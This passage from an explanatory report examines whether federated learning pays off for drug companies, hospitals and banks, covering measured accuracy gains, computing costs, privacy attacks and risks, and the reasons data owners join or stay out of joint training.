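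The gains were larger for assays that measured toxicity or how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, and for assays that were still producing data. A company could also avoid losses on particular assays by comparing its local and joint models on separate data after training and keeping the better one for each assay.

Computing cost $1.189 million in the third year, or about $119,000 per company, on top of staff time, data preparation and an external security audit. Whether the gain of 0.012 is worth the expense depends on how many failed experiments it prevents. All ten companies reported benefits for some assays and planned to use the models internally.

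### Five drug companies with a larger gain

OpenFold3 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with a molecule bound to it. Such predictions matter because most drugs work by binding to a protein. The main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris ran the joint training in which AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda fine-tuned OpenFold3 on 20,167 private structures, roughly tripling the relevant data.

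They tested the result on 1,056 private structures held out of training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives the figures for the starting model and the joint model. *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal NetEase (网易), gives those for Boltz-2, the strongest public competitor.

| Model | Accurate contact area between protein and molecule | Molecule in the right place |
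|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before fine-tuning | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2 | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| Joint model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The team also fine-tuned OpenFold3 only on public structures up to November 2025, and that model did clearly worse than the joint model, so newer public data don't explain the improvement. The joint model also got better at predicting how proteins bind to each other, which was not a goal of the training.

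NetEase attributes the larger gain compared with MELLODDY to a better base model, more mature software and improved federated algorithms. But the two projects also measure gains against different baselines. MELLODDY's 4% is a gain over what each company could do alone, while the 16.5 and 17.9 points in the table are gains over a public model. Any of the five companies could have captured some of that improvement without joining, by fine-tuning OpenFold3 on its own several thousand structures.

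Apheris states in its overview that the joint model also won this more relevant comparison, beating every model fine-tuned on one company's data, but it doesn't give the margins there. The test structures came from all five companies, and each company chose projects that the others were unlikely to have in their training data. A model fine-tuned by one company was therefore tested mostly on unfamiliar proteins. It might do much better on that company's own projects, where the company would use it.

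The companies' later decisions offer some indirect evidence. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have signed up for a second project with AstraZeneca to predict how strongly molecules bind. They know how the first model performed on their own targets and apparently found the collaboration worth continuing. Astex and Takeda haven't joined, but this doesn't show that they lost anything, since members choose projects based on their scientific priorities.

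### Hospitals gain according to size and model

The EXAM study answers the question more directly for hospitals. Twenty institutes trained a model on chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results during the pandemic. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the joint model's average ROC-AUC was above 0.92, 16% higher than the local models' average. It also reports a 38% improvement in generalisation to other sites. Better generalisation matters to a company that wants to sell the model, but little to a hospital that will use it only on its own patients.

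FeTS was larger, with 71 sites on six continents, but its results are less useful for deciding whether to join a collaboration. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) found that the jointly trained model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of a brain tumour that surgeons target, and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. This comparison doesn't show how much of that improvement a large cancer centre could achieve alone with hundreds of its own scans.

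Gains also differ widely between hospitals, which averages don't show. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared local and joint models for 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. The substantial, statistically significant gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, and the gain shrank as the number of local patients rose. The study tested methods on hospital data, so it provides little evidence about the practical work of running a network.

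The average gain in that study depended heavily on the type of model:

| Model | Average change in AUC from joint training |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.002 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | +0.053 |
| Neural network | +0.060 |

A small hospital's gain from joint training is the difference in performance between the joint model and the best model of any type it could train alone. Using a neural network as the solo model can overstate this gain, because neural networks need a lot of data and a small hospital that trains one alone gets a poor model. The hospital could use logistic regression instead, so its gain may be well below 0.060.

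*Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction* reports a similar pattern among 4,029 COVID-19 patients at five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Joint training improved the neural network at all five hospitals, but improved a simpler regression model at only three. Because the hospitals belong to one health system, their data are more alike and their legal position is easier than would be the case for independent hospitals.

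### Banks and artificial transactions

Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 banks on ten million artificial transactions. Plenitude Consulting's *Swift & Global Banks Trial AI for Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that the joint models were twice as effective at detecting fraud in real time as a model trained on one institution's data.

Artificial transactions contain only the fraud their designers put in. If they spread each scheme over several banks, joint training has an advantage that may be larger or smaller with real payments. "Twice as effective" also doesn't show how many honest payments the model would block, and a bank loses customers if it blocks too many. Nor does a single figure for 13 banks show whether the largest bank, which sees the most fraud on its own, gained anything.

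There is good reason to expect some benefit, though. Google Cloud, Swift's technology partner, points out that schemes spanning several banks and countries are hard to detect from one institution's limited data. Federated learning solves only part of this problem, because each bank still computes its updates from its own transactions and no one traces money between banks. The trial also let banks verify suspicious accounts in real time, which addresses that gap more directly.

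### What would privacy noise have cost?

The small size of MELLODDY's gains helps to explain why its members rejected differential privacy. For a company that scores 0.7 alone, noise that lowers the joint score by more than 0.012 makes joining worse than staying out. In Tran and colleagues' experiments with language models, noise at ε = 3 lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but MELLODDY would have needed a form of protection that reduced performance much less than that. Collaborators with larger gains, such as small hospitals, can tolerate more noise.

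MELLODDY trained without adding noise, which left privacy risks. Its security team attacked a single company's update and could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a compound was in the training data. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and a secret mask known to all ten companies also hides the sum from it. The companies can still see the sum, and one that detects a compound in it could guess the owner if only one rival works on the disease the compound targets.

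The OpenFold3 group also attacked its own model, trying to reconstruct training structures and to detect which structures it was trained on. 网易 reports that neither attack found a usable leak. The researchers add that an attacker would need a compound's complete experimental structure to confirm that it was in the training data, and so would learn almost nothing new. But a rival that had worked out the same structure for its own project would learn that a competitor is interested in the molecule, and MELLODDY gave discoveries of this kind the highest severity in its risk analysis.

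Withstanding a few attacks also doesn't rule out leaks that other attacks would find. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) found that combining several attacks increases the risk of exposing training data. Molecules from rare classes were the most exposed, and these are often the most valuable to a drug company. Models that represent molecules as graphs of connected atoms may leak less.

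Google's keyboard models, the prize-winning pandemic forecast and the tests on London schools have a stated ε, but none compares a noisy joint model with an organisation's own noise-free model. So none is a close precedent for what an independent hospital that could train alone without noise would gain from joint training at, say, ε = 1.

### Why do owners join or refuse?

Drug companies avoid pooling data mainly because the data are valuable. Much of MELLODDY's data had no patent protection yet, so a company that disclosed its data could have lost its claim to a future drug. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, describes companies that refuse to share compound libraries even when the compounds have failed. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* likewise rules out merging toxicology datasets because of confidentiality and intellectual property.

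However, companies don't treat all data alike. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that they shared more than 10,000 drug safety studies under a European project called eTRANSAFE. Competitors may learn less about a company's plans from a safety study of an existing compound than from the structures the company is currently working on. An owner can therefore sometimes share part of its data openly and reserve joint training for the rest.

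Companies join to get access to data they can't get elsewhere. Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold* reproduces a passage from *Nature* in which John Karanicolas of AbbVie says that the structures missing from the public archive are exactly those the company has internally. The members also own the resulting model, and at the outset had no plans to offer it to anyone else. A company that stays out therefore can't wait and use the finished model, which removes one temptation to free-ride.

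Companies can also collaborate to stay independent. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains drug companies' funding of open models as a way to avoid depending on Google. A company may accept little or no gain in accuracy if the alternative is relying on a supplier that can later raise its prices.

Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform gives other companies access to some of Lilly's models, and in return Lilly trains those models on their data. Aliza Apple, who heads the platform, describes better models as "the entire premise of the project" in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. A small biotechnology company benefits if Lilly's models are better than the ones it could build alone, which they probably are because it has little data of its own.

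Banks have less to fear from helping one another, because a bank gains little when criminals defraud a competitor, especially if the same criminals then try their methods on it. In statements published by Swift, David Buckthought of the Australian bank ANZ calls fraud a global problem that affects all financial institutions, and Isabel Schmidt of BNY praises Swift for bringing competitors together. Both spoke as participants in a publicity release, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about costs.

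Joint training can take considerable computing and effort even when everyone wants to take part. The five OpenFold3 companies needed 80 high-end graphics processors, 16 each, for close to a month. Every company had to approve the software under its own security rules and convert its structures to a common format. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that all five had to train at the same time, because each round waits for the slowest member. If one company takes 24 seconds longer per round than the others, it adds more than three hours over 500 rounds, and if one can't run at all, training stops for everyone.

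Training took less than ten weeks, but the whole project took much longer. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* dates the project's announcement to 1 October 2025, and the scientific press covered the results in September 2026. This delay is a drawback of joining for an owner that needs a better model within a few months.

Collaborations also need a trustworthy organiser. MELLODDY required at least three companies to review every change to the audited software. FAITE, a collaboration on antibodies and other biological drugs, hired a law firm instead. Faegre Drinker's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) describes how the firm collected information from the companies and gave them anonymised analyses for planning. This protects companies when they must reveal something about their data before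 secure training begins.

Secure aggregation makes it hard to measure who contributed what, which is a problem if the members want to sell the model. MELLODDY's developers considered letting companies calculate their own scores, but that would require a way to verify the calculations. OpenFold3's members avoid part of the problem because each receives the whole model.

For hospitals, legal concerns can outweigh these considerations. The Swedish heart-failure pilot kept records in place, but this did not settle the legal question, so a hospital still has to assess the exchanged models almost as carefully as a transfer of patient data. That assessment takes the same work whether the expected gain is large or small, so it most discourages larger hospitals, which have less to gain.

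### Which collaborations are missing?

The Swedish pilot is unusual because outsiders know it stopped. A company that abandons joint training after a disappointing test has little reason to tell its competitors, and journals and vendors prefer to report successes. Apheris, for example, sells the software behind the OpenFold3 project, and Swift runs the network that would carry its fraud service.

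Even modest selection in which results get published can make joint training appear to help. Suppose joint training makes no difference on average, but results vary between groups with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If groups publish only when they gain more than one point, about one in six will publish, and their average reported gain will be 1.5 points.

Similar selection occurs within collaborations. Early descriptions of the OpenFold3 consortium named Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim as members, but neither was among the five companies that trained the model. They may have had other priorities or not been ready in time. Either way, the results cover only companies that expected enough benefit to take part in the training, and a hospital or bank that is still undecided may have less to gain than they did.
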